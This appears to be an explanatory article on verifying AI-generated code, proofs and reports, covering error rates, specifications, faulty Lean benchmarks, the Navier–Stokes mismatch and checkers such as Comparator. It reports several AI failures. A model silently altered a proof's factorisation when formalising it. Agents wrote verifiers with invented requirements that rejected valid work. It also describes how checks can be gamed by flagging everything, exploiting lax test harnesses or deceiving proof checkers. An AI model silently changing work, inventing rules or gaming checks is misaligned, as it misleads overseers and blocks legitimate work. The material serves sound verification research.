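# Designing verifiers for AI-generated code, proofs and reports

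## What a verifier does and what its verdict is worth

Verifying AI-generated work means checking a program, mathematical proof or written report and deciding whether to accept it. AI systems now produce such work faster than people can read it, so other programs and AI models increasingly do the checking. Much of what is known about how far to trust these checkers comes from software testing and elementary statistics, and predates current AI systems.

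The *artifact* is the code, proof or report being checked, and the *generator* is the AI system that wrote it. The *verifier* is any person, program or model whose job is to accept or reject the artifact. Verifiers rely on different kinds of checks. *Stop Hand-Holding Your Coding Agent* (Macedo, 2026) classifies the checks in a public library of fifty automated workflows for coding agents. Half relied mainly on a deterministic test, such as whether a program exits without an error. A fifth relied mainly on a written rule, such as a required file format, and 22% on a model's judgement.

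For example, a developer might ask an AI assistant for a function that checks whether a year is a leap year. A set of tests then runs the function on a few years, and it passes.

The largest recent case involving proofs dates from 6 October 2026, when OpenAI published 722 AI-written mathematical preprints. It withdrew three the next day over a sign error and revised 14 others, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers*. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that about 42% of the main results came with a version in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. It also reports that the MIT mathematician Andrew Sutherland is worried about the other results and expects some to contain errors.

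Most verifiers of reports have been people. Peer reviewers accepted 4,841 papers for NeurIPS 2025, a large machine-learning conference. The company GPTZero then audited those papers and found 53 with fabricated citations. *HALLMARK* (Kim, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026) takes this case as the starting point for a benchmark of citation checkers.

### When checking costs less than producing

Handing work to a verifier makes most sense when checking takes much less work than producing, and factorisation is the clearest example. In September 2026 Eric Lu, an engineer at the AI start-up Cognition, announced a factor of RSA-260, a 260-digit challenge number that is the product of two large primes. How he found it is unclear. Scientific American's *Was this record-setting encryption crack a fluke—or the new normal?* could report little about his method beyond his remark, perhaps a joke, about pencil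 and paper. The previous record, for RSA-250, took 2,700 core-years of computing according to *New record set for cryptographic challenge* (2020), and a member of the team that set that record expected RSA-260 to take roughly three times as much.

None of this matters to the check. Cook, in *New RSA number factored*, prints both factors, and multiplying them either gives RSA-260 or it doesn't. A reader can do a small piece of the work by hand: the factors end in 581 and 379, 581 × 379 = 220,199, and RSA-260 does end in 199. (A wrong pair of factors would also pass that little test now and then, which is a reason to do the whole multiplication.)

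Producers can sometimes deliberately make their results easy to check. Proving that a large number is prime takes a lot of computation, but the prover can provide a certificate, a short record that another computer can verify quickly. Cook (2024), in *Asymmetric generation / verification costs*, describes several kinds of certificate and where they become hard to get. One example is enough to show that a solution exists, but showing that none exists requires ruling out everything the search might have missed. Much of what people want verifiers to establish is a claim of this second kind. For example, "the function is correct" means that no input makes it fail.

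For other tasks, checking a solution takes as much effort as producing it, or more. Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, observes that following someone else's data-processing code can take as long as writing it, and that fact-checking every statement in an essay can take longer than writing the essay. An answer key or a thorough set of tests lets a checker get through any number of solutions quickly, but someone has to write them first.

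A long argument in prose is among the hardest things to verify, because one wrong step can undo whatever rests on it and no quick calculation can replace reading the whole. On 26 October 2026 OpenAI announced a 1,147-page proof about Yang–Mills theory, part of the mathematics underneath particle physics. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that OpenAI is withholding the proof while a committee of five physicists decides what to do, and that the committee wants to be convinced it is correct before releasing it. Bad writing makes checking even harder. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician describes a senior colleague who tried to read the AI-written paper on one of his favourite problems. The colleague never got far enough to look for errors, because he found the paper so unintelligible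 that, as a journal editor, he would have rejected it.

### The oracle problem

A verifier needs something to compare the artifact with. Software testers call this a *test oracle*. Barr, Harman and colleagues, in *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, define it as a procedure that distinguishes correct from incorrect behaviour and trace the term to William Howden's 1978 work. The *oracle problem* is the difficulty of getting a reliable oracle.

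*LLM-Based Test Oracles* (Mughal and Bilal, 2026) uses a leap-year function as its running example. A year is a leap year if it is divisible by 4, except that a century year must also be divisible by 400. Suppose the generated code omits the exception and returns "true" for 1900. Running the function shows its output but not whether that output is correct. A verifier that has the calendar rule from another source will reject the function, but one that works out the expected answer from the code will get "true" and pass it. Checks of the second kind can catch later changes in behaviour, but they can't catch a bug that is already there.

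Mughal and Bilal advise asking what one would cite to defend a verdict. It might be a *specification* (a written or formal statement of what the artifact must satisfy), the code itself, or only what the judging model learned in training. Of the 83 peer-reviewed studies in their survey, 42 described verifiers that used no external specification. They note that their case for trusting some of these sources over others is conceptual and doesn't rest on measured error rates.

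A verifier without a specification can check whether several programs agree, but agreement doesn't establish that their answer is correct, because the programs may share a defect. *Auditing and Decomposing Feedback-Driven Evolution in LLM Test Generation* (2026) describes a panel of previously accepted programs that all run the same input. For this reason, the paper treats a unanimous answer only as agreement, not as truth.

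A verifier for reports often uses a database as its oracle, but databases are incomplete, and real papers are routinely missing from one or another. When Kim and colleagues let language models look up citations, the models tended to flag a reference as soon as one database returned no match. The share of genuine references that Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrongly flagged was about 3.4 times as high with lookups as without them.

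### Two kinds of error, and a worked example

A verifier can err by passing a defective artifact, which is a *false acceptance*, or by failing or flagging a sound one, which is a *false rejection*. Its *recall* is the share of real defects that it reports, and its *precision* is the share of its reported defects that are real.

The more familiar term "false positive" is best avoided here because different fields use it with opposite meanings. Kim and colleagues use it for a genuine citation that the checker flagged. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a synthesis of studies of the verifiers that developers use to train models, uses it for a wrong answer that the verifier accepted.

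Suppose a verifier wrongly accepts 30% of defective artifacts and wrongly rejects 10% of sound ones. Given 1,000 artifacts, 200 of them defective, it accepts 60 of the defective ones and flags the other 140. It accepts 720 of the 800 sound artifacts and flags the other 80. So 780 artifacts pass, of which 60 (7.7%) are defective, and 140 of the 220 flags (64%) are correct. The table repeats the calculation for the same verifier and a better generator, whose 1,000 artifacts include only 20 defective ones.

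| | 200 of 1,000 defective | 20 of 1,000 defective |
|---|---|---|
| Defective, accepted (30%) | 60 | 6 |
| Defective, flagged (70%) | 140 | 14 |
| Sound, accepted (90%) | 720 | 882 |
| Sound, flagged (10%) | 80 | 98 |
| Defective share of everything accepted | 60/780 = 7.7% | 6/888 = 0.7% |
| Precision (share of flags that are right) | 140/220 = 64% | 14/112 = 12.5% |

Recall is 70% in both columns, but the *base rate*, the share of artifacts that were defective to begin with, differs. A defective artifact is a third as likely to pass as a sound one (30% against 90%), so a pass divides the odds of a defect by three. It is seven times as likely to be flagged (70% against 10%), so a flag multiplies the odds by seven. In the first column the odds start at 1 to 4, and a pass lowers them to 1 to 12. In the second they start at 1 to 49, and a pass lowers them to 1 to 147. A flag in the second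 column raises them only to 1 to 7, so seven in eight flags there are false alarms.

A low defect rate among accepted work is therefore rather weak evidence of a good verifier. In the second column, 98% of the accepted work would be sound even if someone accepted all 1,000 artifacts unread.

Citation checking is close to the case in the second column. Kim and colleagues measured checkers' error rates on their benchmark and calculated how precise the checkers would be if 2% of citations were fabricated, a level they consider realistic for a conference. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the best precision of the independent checkers, with about 16% of its flags correct. It caught fewer than half of the fabrications but wrongly flagged only 5% of genuine references. DeepSeek-V3.2 caught 91% of the fabrications but also flagged 70% of the genuine references, so fewer than one in 35 of its flags would be correct.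 The exact figures deserve some caution because most of the benchmark's fabrications are synthetic alterations of real entries, and absolute rates varied considerably with the wording of the prompt. Precision would still depend on the base rate if the error rates were different.

Error rates of 30% and 10% are roughly realistic for at least one verifier. The synthesis *Checking the Checkers* cites a language model that produced 33.6% false acceptances and 16.2% false rejections on the MATH-500 set of mathematics problems. Other verifiers reject correct answers more often than they accept wrong ones. The same synthesis cites AceMath-7B-RM, a model that scores answers to mathematics problems, which accepted 2.0% of the wrong answers and rejected 39.2% of the correct ones on a test with artificially corrupted answers. *VerifierBench* (2026) reports a similar pattern in checking programs written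 by 19 models. Depending on the model, the programs rejected 79% to 96% of invalid solutions but accepted only 21% to 70% of valid ones. A low false-acceptance rate alone therefore does not show that a verifier is good, since a program that rejects everything has a false-acceptance rate of zero.

A published false-accept rate also depends on its denominator. *KernelAudit* (2026) reports rates of 52% to 67% for verifiers of GPU kernels, small programs that run on graphics processors. These are percentages of accepted kernels, so the matching figure in the table is 7.7%, not 30%. The rates are still very high, but some of the gap may arise because the study used its own contracts to judge the kernels, and these may differ from the rules the generators worked under.

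### Three methods of checking

A single error rate also hides which defects a verifier misses. The later sections deal with three methods that leave very different things unchecked.

*Machine-checked proof* covers every case of a formal statement. Somebody writes the statement and its proof in a language such as Lean, and a small program called the proof kernel accepts or rejects the proof. For the leap-year function, an accepted proof would cover every year. The remaining doubt is mostly about whether the formal statement is the one the reader has in mind. In September 2026, OpenAI released a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, together with a Lean version. Hindustan Times reports that a team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge showed in October that the Lean version does not correspond to the written paper. Hansen thinks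 the Lean code does reflect a solution, and OpenAI says its models may have found two distinct proofs, but in either case the Lean check did not verify the paper.

In *property testing*, the tester states a property that must hold for every input, and a program tries many inputs, often random ones, in search of a violation. For example, a correct leap-year function must return "false" for any century year that isn't divisible by 400. The faulty function violates this property in three years out of every 400, so a test of 100 years drawn at random would miss the bug about 47% of the time. The choice of property matters just as much. A correct function also satisfies "Every year reported as a leap year is divisible by 4", but so does the faulty one, so testing that property would not expose the bug however many years were sampled.

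*Red-team review* is a deliberate search for failures by a person or a model that tries to break the artifact. A single counterexample, a concrete case on which the artifact fails, proves that the artifact is flawed. A search that finds nothing is much harder to interpret, because the searcher may not have been good enough. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) reports that fully automated systems found 54 of 63 planted vulnerabilities, or 86%, in the final of the AI Cyber Challenge, a 2025 contest run by the US defence research agency DARPA. The systems also found eighteen real flaws that nobody had known about. How many more such flaws they missed is unknown, and it can't be calculated from the share of planted vulnerabilities they found.

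### Independence and incentives

The worked example assumed that the verifier's rates of 30% and 10% are fixed, which depends on two conditions, one of them *independence*. Ghanem defines independence as a property of a pair, so the same verifier may be independent of one generator and share the blind spots of another. When the verifier's errors are correlated with the generator's, a miss rate measured on defects from other sources will be too low for that generator's defects. If the true miss rate were 60% instead of 30%, the verifier would accept 120 defective artifacts, and 14% of everything it passed would be defective.

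The other condition is *incentives*, meaning what the verifier gains from passing an artifact, flagging it, or checking it carefully. If the reward counts only the defects a model catches, the model can get the full reward by flagging all 1,000 artifacts without reading any of them. Its recall would be 100% and its precision 20%.

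## What the artifact is checked against, and who writes it

The error rates in the worked example depend on someone already being able to tell sound artifacts from defective ones. That judgement usually requires a specification, and people and models make mistakes in specifications just as they do in programs. A verifier that correctly applies a faulty specification will still pass bad work or reject good work.

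### From a request to a specification

Suppose someone asks for a function that sorts a list of numbers. A computer can't check a program against that request until somebody makes it more precise. One way is to write a *contract*, which consists of a precondition (what the caller must supply) and a postcondition (what the function must then return). Here the precondition could be that the input is a finite list of numbers, and the postcondition that the output is in ascending order. A *theorem statement* expresses the same requirement in a formal language, as the claim that the output is in ascending order for every list of numbers. A *test suite* covers only some inputs, with cases such as "[3, 1, 2] must give [1, 2, 3]".

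Most reports don't fit any of these forms. Their verifiers tend to work from a *rubric*, a list of written criteria such as "each cited paper supports the sentence that cites it". A person or model judges whether the report meets each criterion. *Checking the Checkers* notes that rubrics add a source of error, because the criteria may be wrong as well as the verdicts.

The postcondition above is too weak. A program that ignores its input and returns an empty list satisfies it, because an empty list has no two elements in the wrong order. A formal proof of this would take a line or two, and a proof kernel would rightly accept it. The table adds one clause at a time and shows a wrong program that still satisfies the postcondition.

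| Clause added to the specification | Wrong program that still passes | Its output for [2, 1, 2] |
|---|---|---|
| The output is in ascending order | Returns an empty list | [] |
| The output is as long as the input | Returns a zero for each element | [0, 0, 0] |
| The output and the input contain the same values | Removes duplicates, then pads with copies of the smallest value | [1, 1, 2] |
| Each value occurs as often in the output as in the input | None | – |

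The last clause makes the two before it unnecessary. For plain numbers, only the sorted list is in order and contains each value the right number of times.

A specification can also be too strict. If the function sorts employees by age and two of them are 40, either may come first unless the request specifies their order. A test that compares the output with one stored list will reject a correct program that puts them in the other order. Overly strict specifications therefore lead to false rejections and weak ones to false acceptances, and a single specification can do both.

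### Faulty theorem statements

Developers test theorem-proving models on textbook and competition problems rewritten as Lean statements, but Lean's kernel doesn't check whether those statements match the original problems. In *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026) ran automated checkers over five widely used benchmarks and their revised copies, about 10,000 problems in all. The checkers produced 4,833 findings, of which 398 were mechanically certified, for instance by a counterexample to the supposed theorem. Neither number is a defect rate, because a fault that survives in several copies counts several times, and many of the other findings are only warnings, such as a division where nothing rules out a zero divisor.

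Some faults come from Lean's conventions. Subtraction of natural numbers stops at zero, so 2 − 3 = 0, and the claim that (a − b) + b = a is false for a = 2 and b = 3. Other statements are true only because their assumptions contradict each other, which lets a model prove any conclusion from them. In an early version of one problem about repeating sequences, the Lean statement expressed "N is the smallest period" by assuming that no smaller number is a period. But zero is smaller, and every sequence repeats after a shift of zero, so no sequence could satisfy the assumptions.

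One problem was wrong before anyone translated it into Lean. It gives the integer solutions of x² + y² − 1 = 4xy by the formula x + u√3 = (2 + √3)ⁿ, where u = y − 2x. For n = 1, this gives x = 2, u = 1 and y = 5, which makes the left side 28 and the right side 40. Swapping x and u corrects the formula, which then gives x = 1 and y = 4, making both sides 16. The Lean version also leaves u undefined. Ammanamanchi and colleagues found that such defects can move reported scores in either direction, because a model gets no credit on a false statement, however good the model is, and gets unearned credit on an empty one.

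### The Navier–Stokes mismatch

When a proof exists in two versions, one for people and one for Lean, a sound theorem statement doesn't settle whether the versions match. OpenAI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem has both versions, and the paper is 166 pages long. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reports in *OpenAI 纳维-斯托克斯方程证明方法被指与官方叙事不符* that, according to OpenAI, its AI agents took about 88 hours to find the result, and formalising and checking it took about 17 more. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) compared parts of the two versions by hand in *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation*.

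Their main example is an estimate in Lemma 8.6 of the paper. It concerns a smooth function F on a torus (a square whose opposite edges are joined), with an average value of zero. The operator N differentiates in one fixed direction, and N⁻¹ undoes this. Write $\|F\|_{C^m}$ for the largest size that F or any of its derivatives up to order m reaches. The two versions then read:

- Paper: $\|N^{-1}F\|_{C^m} \le C_m \|F\|_{C^{m+4}}$
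- Lean: $\|N^{-1}F\|_{C^m} \le K_m \|F\|_{C^{m+5}}$

To control m derivatives of the result, the paper uses m + 4 derivatives of F and the Lean code uses m + 5, because the two proofs add up waves differently. F is a sum of waves whose frequencies k form a two-dimensional grid. A bound on m + 4 derivatives forces the waves to shrink at least as fast as |k|^−(m+4). Taking m derivatives of the result cancels m of those powers, and undoing N can cancel one more. The remaining terms shrink like |k|⁻³, and their sum over the grid is finite because 3 is greater than the grid's dimension, 2. The Lean proof uses a more general auxiliary result that works with |k|⁻⁴, so it needs one more derivative.

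The Lean estimate is therefore weaker and doesn't imply the paper's. In a second example from Bastounis and colleagues, a bound on a pressure term, the Lean code reaches a different inequality by a different method, and the two bounds are hard to compare.

A toy case in the same paper shows how this happens. The theorem, which is true, is that p(x) = x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative for x ≥ −1. The written proof factors p(x) as (x − 1)(x + 1)² and claims that both factors are nonnegative. Both steps are wrong. At x = 0 the product is −1, whereas p(0) is 1, and x − 1 is negative for every x below 1. The researchers asked OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to write this argument in Lean. It returned a proof that used the correct factorisation, (x − 1)²(x + 1), without noting the change, and Lean accepted it.

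Nothing in the usual procedure discourages the AI system from departing from the written proof. The system revises its Lean proof, using the written proof as a guide, until Lean accepts it. Lean checks whether this proof establishes the theorem, but not whether it follows the written proof's reasoning. If the written proof is wrong, a faithful translation can never pass, so the system can finish only by finding another proof.

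The formal theorem still stands, because the kernel accepted a complete proof of it, but that proof doesn't support the written argument. The written argument may well be correct, and Bastounis and colleagues don't claim otherwise. But a mathematician who wanted to use Lemma 8.6 in another problem could not cite the Lean code for the four-derivative version. This matters because the paper is what people are trying to learn from, and they are finding it difficult. In NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026), mathematicians who believed the proof was correct said they had so far gained very little understanding from it.

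OpenAI confirmed the discrepancy, according to Deutschlandfunk Nova's *Formel und Code stimmen nicht überein*. OpenAI suggested to Hindustan Times that the models may have found two distinct proofs. This fits the evidence, but it would mean that one of the proofs has not been machine-checked.

The formal theorem also answers only one version of the question. IT之家 reports that the solution relies on an external force acting on the fluid. The official wording of the prize problem allows this, but many mathematicians care more about the case without a force, which remains open. A similar but sharper dispute followed in November, when the committee of physicists handling OpenAI's Yang–Mills result released its Lean code and an assessment. *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt*, a hostile blog post, argues that the code proves a weak form of existence, which the official problem description explicitly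 excludes unless the solver also proves further properties. A proof can be valid but prove the wrong statement, so the committee's validation of the code would not by itself settle the dispute.

Bastounis and colleagues also prove an impossibility theorem, which is easy to overread. In one example, a textbook has a numbered list of polynomial equations, each containing a parameter n. For equation number e, the author picks the smallest n for which the equation has no solution in natural numbers, sets r = 1/(n + 1), and remarks that (r + 1)² = r² + 2r + 1. If such an n exists, the remark is school algebra. If none exists, r is undefined and there is nothing to translate faithfully. No program can tell for every e whether such an n exists, even with access to a device that solves the halting problem (whether a given program ever stops). Lean would still accept a careless translation, because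 its function for the smallest member of a set returns 0 when the set is empty, which makes r equal to 1.

The theorem shows that no translator can handle every possible text correctly. People can still check a particular translation, and the researchers found the Navier–Stokes mismatches by ordinary comparison.

### Tests that pass wrong programs

Test suites for code have defects at least as serious. SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark of real bug reports in which a model's fix counts as correct if it passes a set of tests. *Checking the Checkers* cites an audit in which an attacker searched for known-wrong fixes that would still pass. The attacker found one for 28.5% of the sampled tasks, and for 18.4% in a single attempt. More tests help. On HumanEval, an older set of small programming problems, expanding the tests 80-fold cut models' measured success rates by as much as 28.9%. But the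 extra tests must also be correct. In the SWE-bench audit, tests that a language model wrote as repairs were defective 61.9% of the time, and rejected the reference fix.

Sometimes the tests are fine but the program that reads their results is faulty. *VerifierBench* collected 267 tasks from existing benchmarks and discarded 45 after confirming defects in the benchmarks' own checks. These included all 37 tasks from Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line work. In 35 of them, the code that read the test output counted skipped tests as passes. In three SWE-bench tasks, an empty test report received full credit, so a fix that did nothing could pass.

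### Verifiers written from the task alone

If existing checks are this unreliable, a model could write a new one for each task, and *VerifierBench* measures how well that works. An agent receives the instructions and environment it would get for doing the task, but it must write a program that returns "pass" or "fail" for any submitted solution. This is harder than doing the task in one respect, because the program must recognise every valid solution, while a solver needs to find only one.

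The benchmark covers 222 tasks of three types: calling software tools with the right arguments, changing the state of a simulated system such as a bank's records, and fixing bugs. The researchers run each verifier on 4,993 cases that the agent never saw. These are 222 reference solutions, 1,344 valid variants of them, 2,629 ordinary errors and 798 attacks, which exploit gaps in a check or fake the signs of success.

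The score is the percentage of valid solutions accepted plus the percentage of invalid ones rejected, minus 100. A program that always gives the same verdict scores 0, and a perfect one scores 100. When all 19 models ran in the same agent software, scores ranged from 10.6 to 62.1, with GPT-6 Astra at the top. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 66.2 in Claude Code, Anthropic's own coding tool, the highest of all 36 combinations of model and software. Giving Astra more time to reason hardly changed its overall score.

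The verifiers' tendency to reject valid solutions, noted earlier, varied with the type of task. On average, they accepted 79% of valid solutions in the tool-calling tasks, 40% in the bug fixes and 28% in the simulated systems. In the detailed records for nine models, verifiers that rejected every solution accounted for 88% to 96% of false rejections. This is slightly more hopeful than the averages suggest, because anyone with a correct solution can easily spot such a verifier by running the verifier on it.

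The researchers looked for the causes of some of the false rejections and found that the agents had invented requirements. In a banking task, one agent's list of permitted operations omitted a harmless query for a customer's dispute history, so its verifier rejected all nine valid solutions. In a shopping task, an agent identified office items by keywords that didn't cover headphones. Two verifiers for a fix to the plotting library Matplotlib rejected changes to a directory that the task had not restricted.

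The agents did test their verifiers, but the tests were poor. The researchers examined 16 verifiers with an unjustified requirement of this kind. For eight of them, the agent had tried only solutions that already met the requirement, so the tests could not reveal it. For the other eight, the agent never got any valid solution to pass and submitted the verifier anyway. (The researchers picked these cases to explain known failures, so the even split doesn't show how common each pattern is.)

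### Remedies

One remedy is to have a person read only the specification and leave the machine to check the artifact, which can give the person much less to read. Fermat's Last Theorem fits on one line, while Anthropic's recent Lean proof of it ran to 13 million lines, according to Bastounis and colleagues. They also describe a case in which AI systems did most of the specification reading. In spring 2026 Meta announced that it had translated 26 mathematics textbooks into Lean, and it had relied mainly on other AI systems to judge whether the translations were faithful. Meta claimed to have formalised 56% of the target statements in one of the books, but a Lean user who went through them could not find one without a fatal error.

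Reading the formal text takes expertise, though, and is slow when the text is long. Deutschlandfunk Nova reports that the Navier–Stokes discrepancy emerged only after two weeks of detailed checking. GPT-6 Astra described the same discrepancy in under four minutes, but the researchers had told it which lemma to look at and that they suspected a mistranslation. It is unknown how many false alarms it would raise on 166 pages without those hints.

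Another remedy is to have one agent write the code and a second write the tests from the same contract, without seeing the code. In *Meta-Engineering Harnesses for AI-Native Software Production*, Sengupta, Briggs and Myshakivskyi (2026) describe such a system at their company, HireNimbus, which builds and runs software for small service firms. A model first expands each request into a detailed contract. A second pass removes requirements that the request doesn't support, because later agents treated every extra clause as mandatory. People approve high-stakes changes to contracts. When a test fails, the system tries to determine whether the fault is in the code, the contract or the test setup. If the contract is ambiguous, the system rewrites it before any change to the code.

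This arrangement should catch code that departs from the contract, and it avoids the problem with the leap-year verifier, which took its expected answers from the faulty code. It can't catch what the contract leaves out. The code for an in-app payments feature passed its tests after two rounds, but the final invoice was later found to ignore deposits paid outside the payment system and to apply discounts incorrectly, neither of which the contract had covered. Sengupta and colleagues report on 17 features over several weeks with no comparison group, so their account shows how the method can fail but not how often it succeeds. The *VerifierBench* results are another reason for caution, because the agents there also wrote their checks without seeing the solutions, and those checks rejected many valid ones.

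As the sorting table illustrates, another remedy is to try the specification on deliberately wrong programs and add clauses until it rejects them all. Software testers use a related technique called *mutation testing*, in which they make small changes to a program and check whether any test fails. *VerifierBench* used it to test its own hidden cases. It removed or loosened one check at a time in the reference verifiers, for a total of 1,410 changes, and kept a task only if every change to its verifier altered the verdict on at least one case.

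Wrong programs can reveal that a specification is too weak, but not that it is too strict, because an overly strict specification rejects them too. Detecting an overly strict specification requires correct programs that differ from each other as much as the request allows. *VerifierBench* recommends such tests but doesn't measure how much they help. Testing with correct programs is probably the best place to start when a model wrote the verifier, because many model-written verifiers reject everything.

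Neither sort of program would have prevented the problem with the payments feature unless somebody had thought of the deposits. A program that ignores deposits paid elsewhere is an excellent test of that contract, but only someone who knew customers paid that way would have written such a program.

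## Machine-checked proofs of mathematics and software

A machine-checked proof would not have caught the missing deposits either, because the contract didn't mention them. Such a proof is the strongest check available for what a specification does state, and nobody who relies on it has to trust the person or model that wrote it.

### From statement to verdict

A theorem adapted from the article *Lean (proof assistant)* is short enough to follow through every step of Lean's check:

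```
theorem swap_halves (p : Prop) (q : Prop) : p ∧ q → q ∧ p :=
  fun h => ⟨h.right, h.left⟩
```

The first line is the formal statement that, for any two propositions p and q, if "p and q" holds, then "q and p" holds. The second line is the *proof term*, the object that the kernel checks.

In Lean, a proof of "p and q" is a pair of proofs, one of p and one of q. A proof of "if A, then B" is a function that turns any proof of A into a proof of B. So the second line is a function that takes a pair h and returns a new pair with the halves swapped.

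The kernel works out what each part proves. The input h is a proof of "p and q", so h.left proves p and h.right proves q. The pair ⟨h.right, h.left⟩ therefore proves "q and p", as the statement requires, and the kernel accepts it. If the author had forgotten to swap the halves and written ⟨h.left, h.right⟩, the kernel would have found a proof of p where the statement requires a proof of q, and rejected the term.

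People rarely write long proof terms by hand. They usually call *tactics*, programs that construct the term for them. A tactic called "grind" proves this theorem on its own. The kernel then checks the resulting term. A faulty tactic or a language model may fail to find a proof, but neither can get a wrong one past a correct kernel.

An accepted proof can still be worthless, because Lean lets authors declare *axioms*, statements that the kernel accepts without proof. Someone could declare a conjecture as an axiom and then "prove" it in one line by citing the axiom. The kernel would accept this, since the conclusion follows from the axiom. Authors can also write "sorry" in place of a missing proof, and Lean records this as an axiom too. A careful verifier therefore uses Lean to list the axioms a theorem depends on.

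Lean has three standard axioms. Propext makes two propositions equal if each implies the other. Quot.sound is used to group objects and treat each group as a single object, and Classical.choice picks an element from any collection that isn't empty. The theorem above needs none of them. A checked Lean proof shows only that its statement follows, by Lean's rules, from the axioms it uses.

### Why a small kernel is enough

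The kernel applies the same few rules to every proof, so a longer proof takes more time to check but doesn't require trust in anything new. Human review becomes less reliable as proofs get longer. A referee who judged 99.999% of lines correctly would still misjudge about 170 lines in a proof of 17 million, and one bad line can invalidate the proof.

Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* considers the worry that using one computer to check another's work is circular. It responds that the two programs are very different, since an AI model is statistical while the kernel follows fixed logical rules exactly.

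A rejection is much less informative than an acceptance. The theorem may still be true, and the proof may need only a small repair. A checker can also stop partway through a correct proof because it has reached its step limit.

What remains to be trusted is a fairly short list:

| What one trusts | What could go wrong | What reduces the risk |
|---|---|---|
| The statement and its definitions | They don't mean what the reader thinks | Experts read them |
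| The axioms | One of them assumes the result | Lean lists them |
| The kernel | A bug lets an invalid step through | Other kernels check the same proof |
| The build | Code in the project interferes with the check | A sandbox, and a check on exported data |
| The computer | The operating system or hardware fails | Other people repeat the check |

The build is the least obvious item. Lean is also a general-purpose programming language, and a project can run its own code while Lean compiles it. cr.yp.to's *Verifying leangoppa* (2023), a guide to checking one such project, warned that malicious code anywhere in Lean or in the project could spoil the verification or destroy files. Honest authors can also make mistakes, such as leaving the file that contains the proof out of the build. The Lean community's *Did you prove it?*, a checklist for people who believe they have proved something, asks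 whether the project compiles and whether Lean is actually checking the proof.

Lean users knew that a determined cheat could exploit these gaps. In a December 2025 chat in the Lean community's archive (2025), Violeta Hernández recalled that when someone proposed a blockchain of verified Lean proofs, other users immediately came up with various ways to cheat it. A participant in the same discussion asked for a tool called Comparator to be thoroughly tested before anybody needed it, and the need arose less than eleven months later.

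### Comparator

Comparator handles the case in which the author of a proof may be trying to deceive the person checking it. The Lean FRO, the non-profit organisation that develops Lean, originally wrote it for a series of competitions in which language models submit proofs. The person who wants the proof supplies a *challenge* file, which contains the theorem with "sorry" where the proof should be. The other side supplies a *solution* file with the same theorem and a real proof. According to its documentation, Lean's *Comparator*, the program then works as follows:

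1. It compiles each file in a sandbox, where the file's code can write to the project's build directory and almost nowhere else.
2. A separate program exports the compiled definitions, statements and proof terms as data.
3. Comparator checks that the solution proves the same statement as the challenge, and that every definition behind the statement is the same in both.
4. It checks that the proof uses only permitted axioms, normally the three standard ones.
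5. It runs the exported solution through Lean's kernel.

The comparison of definitions prevents cheating by copying a theorem about a function's zeros word for word while redefining the function so that it has none. The theorem would then be trivially true, and the kernel would correctly accept it.

Comparator's guarantee holds only if the challenge and everything it imports are trustworthy, the sandbox is secure, and the user has not already compiled the solution, whose code could then have altered the challenge file. The guarantee also depends on Lean's kernel being correct, but users can reduce this dependence by enabling a second kernel, nanoda, which is written in Rust. Both kernels must then accept the proof, so an invalid proof can pass this check only if it exploits a bug in each.

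The guarantee is much weaker when a challenge leaves a definition for the solver to fill in. Suppose a challenge asks for a proposition and a proof that it is equivalent to the Riemann Hypothesis. The person setting the challenge hopes for the answer "true" or "false", but a solver can fill in the Riemann Hypothesis itself, and the proof is immediate because every proposition is equivalent to itself. Lean's documentation warns that another verifier, possibly a person, must always look at such solutions.

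### Independent kernels

Lean users have written many alternative kernels, and their quality varies. Lean's Kernel Arena, a public test of these proof checkers, was testing 36 of them in late 2026. The tests include 97 invalid proofs, 150 valid ones and 30 corner cases with no expected answer. The largest valid test is Mathlib, Lean's main library of formalised mathematics.

The ranking is based first on how few invalid proofs a checker accepted. Ties are broken by how few valid proofs it rejected, then by speed. A checker may decline a test, which doesn't count as an error. The table shows a selection.

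| Checker (language) | 97 invalid proofs | 150 valid proofs | Computing time for Mathlib |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official kernel (C++) | Rejected all | Accepted all | 33.7 min |
| nanoda (Rust) | Rejected all | Accepted 148, declined 2 | 16.0 min |
| con-leche (Lean) | Rejected 94, declined 3 | Accepted 144, declined 6 | 17.0 min |
| con-ron (Rust) | Rejected 94, declined 3 | Accepted 144, declined 6 | 9.6 min |
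| lean4lean (Lean) | Rejected all | Accepted 143, rejected 7 | 40.3 min |
| nanoclo-fortran (Fortran) | Rejected 91, accepted 6 | Accepted 148, declined 2 | Crashed |

Of the 36 checkers, 27 accepted no invalid proof and the other nine accepted between one and six. The official kernel made no mistakes in either direction, but, as with the planted vulnerabilities in the AI Cyber Challenge, such a score doesn't reveal how many unknown faults remain. (The Arena's maintainers ask for more tests, especially invalid proofs.)

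Hindustan Times acknowledges that Lean has had bugs, but argues that a bug in one version of the kernel is unlikely to be in another, since programmers have written versions in several languages. The Arena's results partly support this. In a test called rec-rule-proof-irrel-nested, 28 checkers, including the official one, rejected an invalid proof, but six others, written in five different languages, accepted it. Judging by their names, those six come from four separate projects, two of which have two versions each. Perhaps the rule in question is easy to misread. Writing a checker in a new language protects against a slip in the code, but not against a shared misunderstanding of what the code should do.

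A kernel could also implement Lean's rules perfectly and still accept a false theorem if the rules themselves were inconsistent. To address this, two of the checkers, con-leche and con-ron, each come with a formal proof, relative to set theory, that the checker can't accept a false proof. Anyone who accepts that formal proof and the usual foundations of mathematics has reason to believe the checker's verdict without taking Lean's logic on faith.

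### The Riemann Hypothesis

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis that he had found with the company's model Claude. The hypothesis, which dates from 1859, is that every zero of the zeta function has real part 1/2, apart from the zeros at the negative even integers. The zeta function is closely tied to the distribution of the prime numbers.

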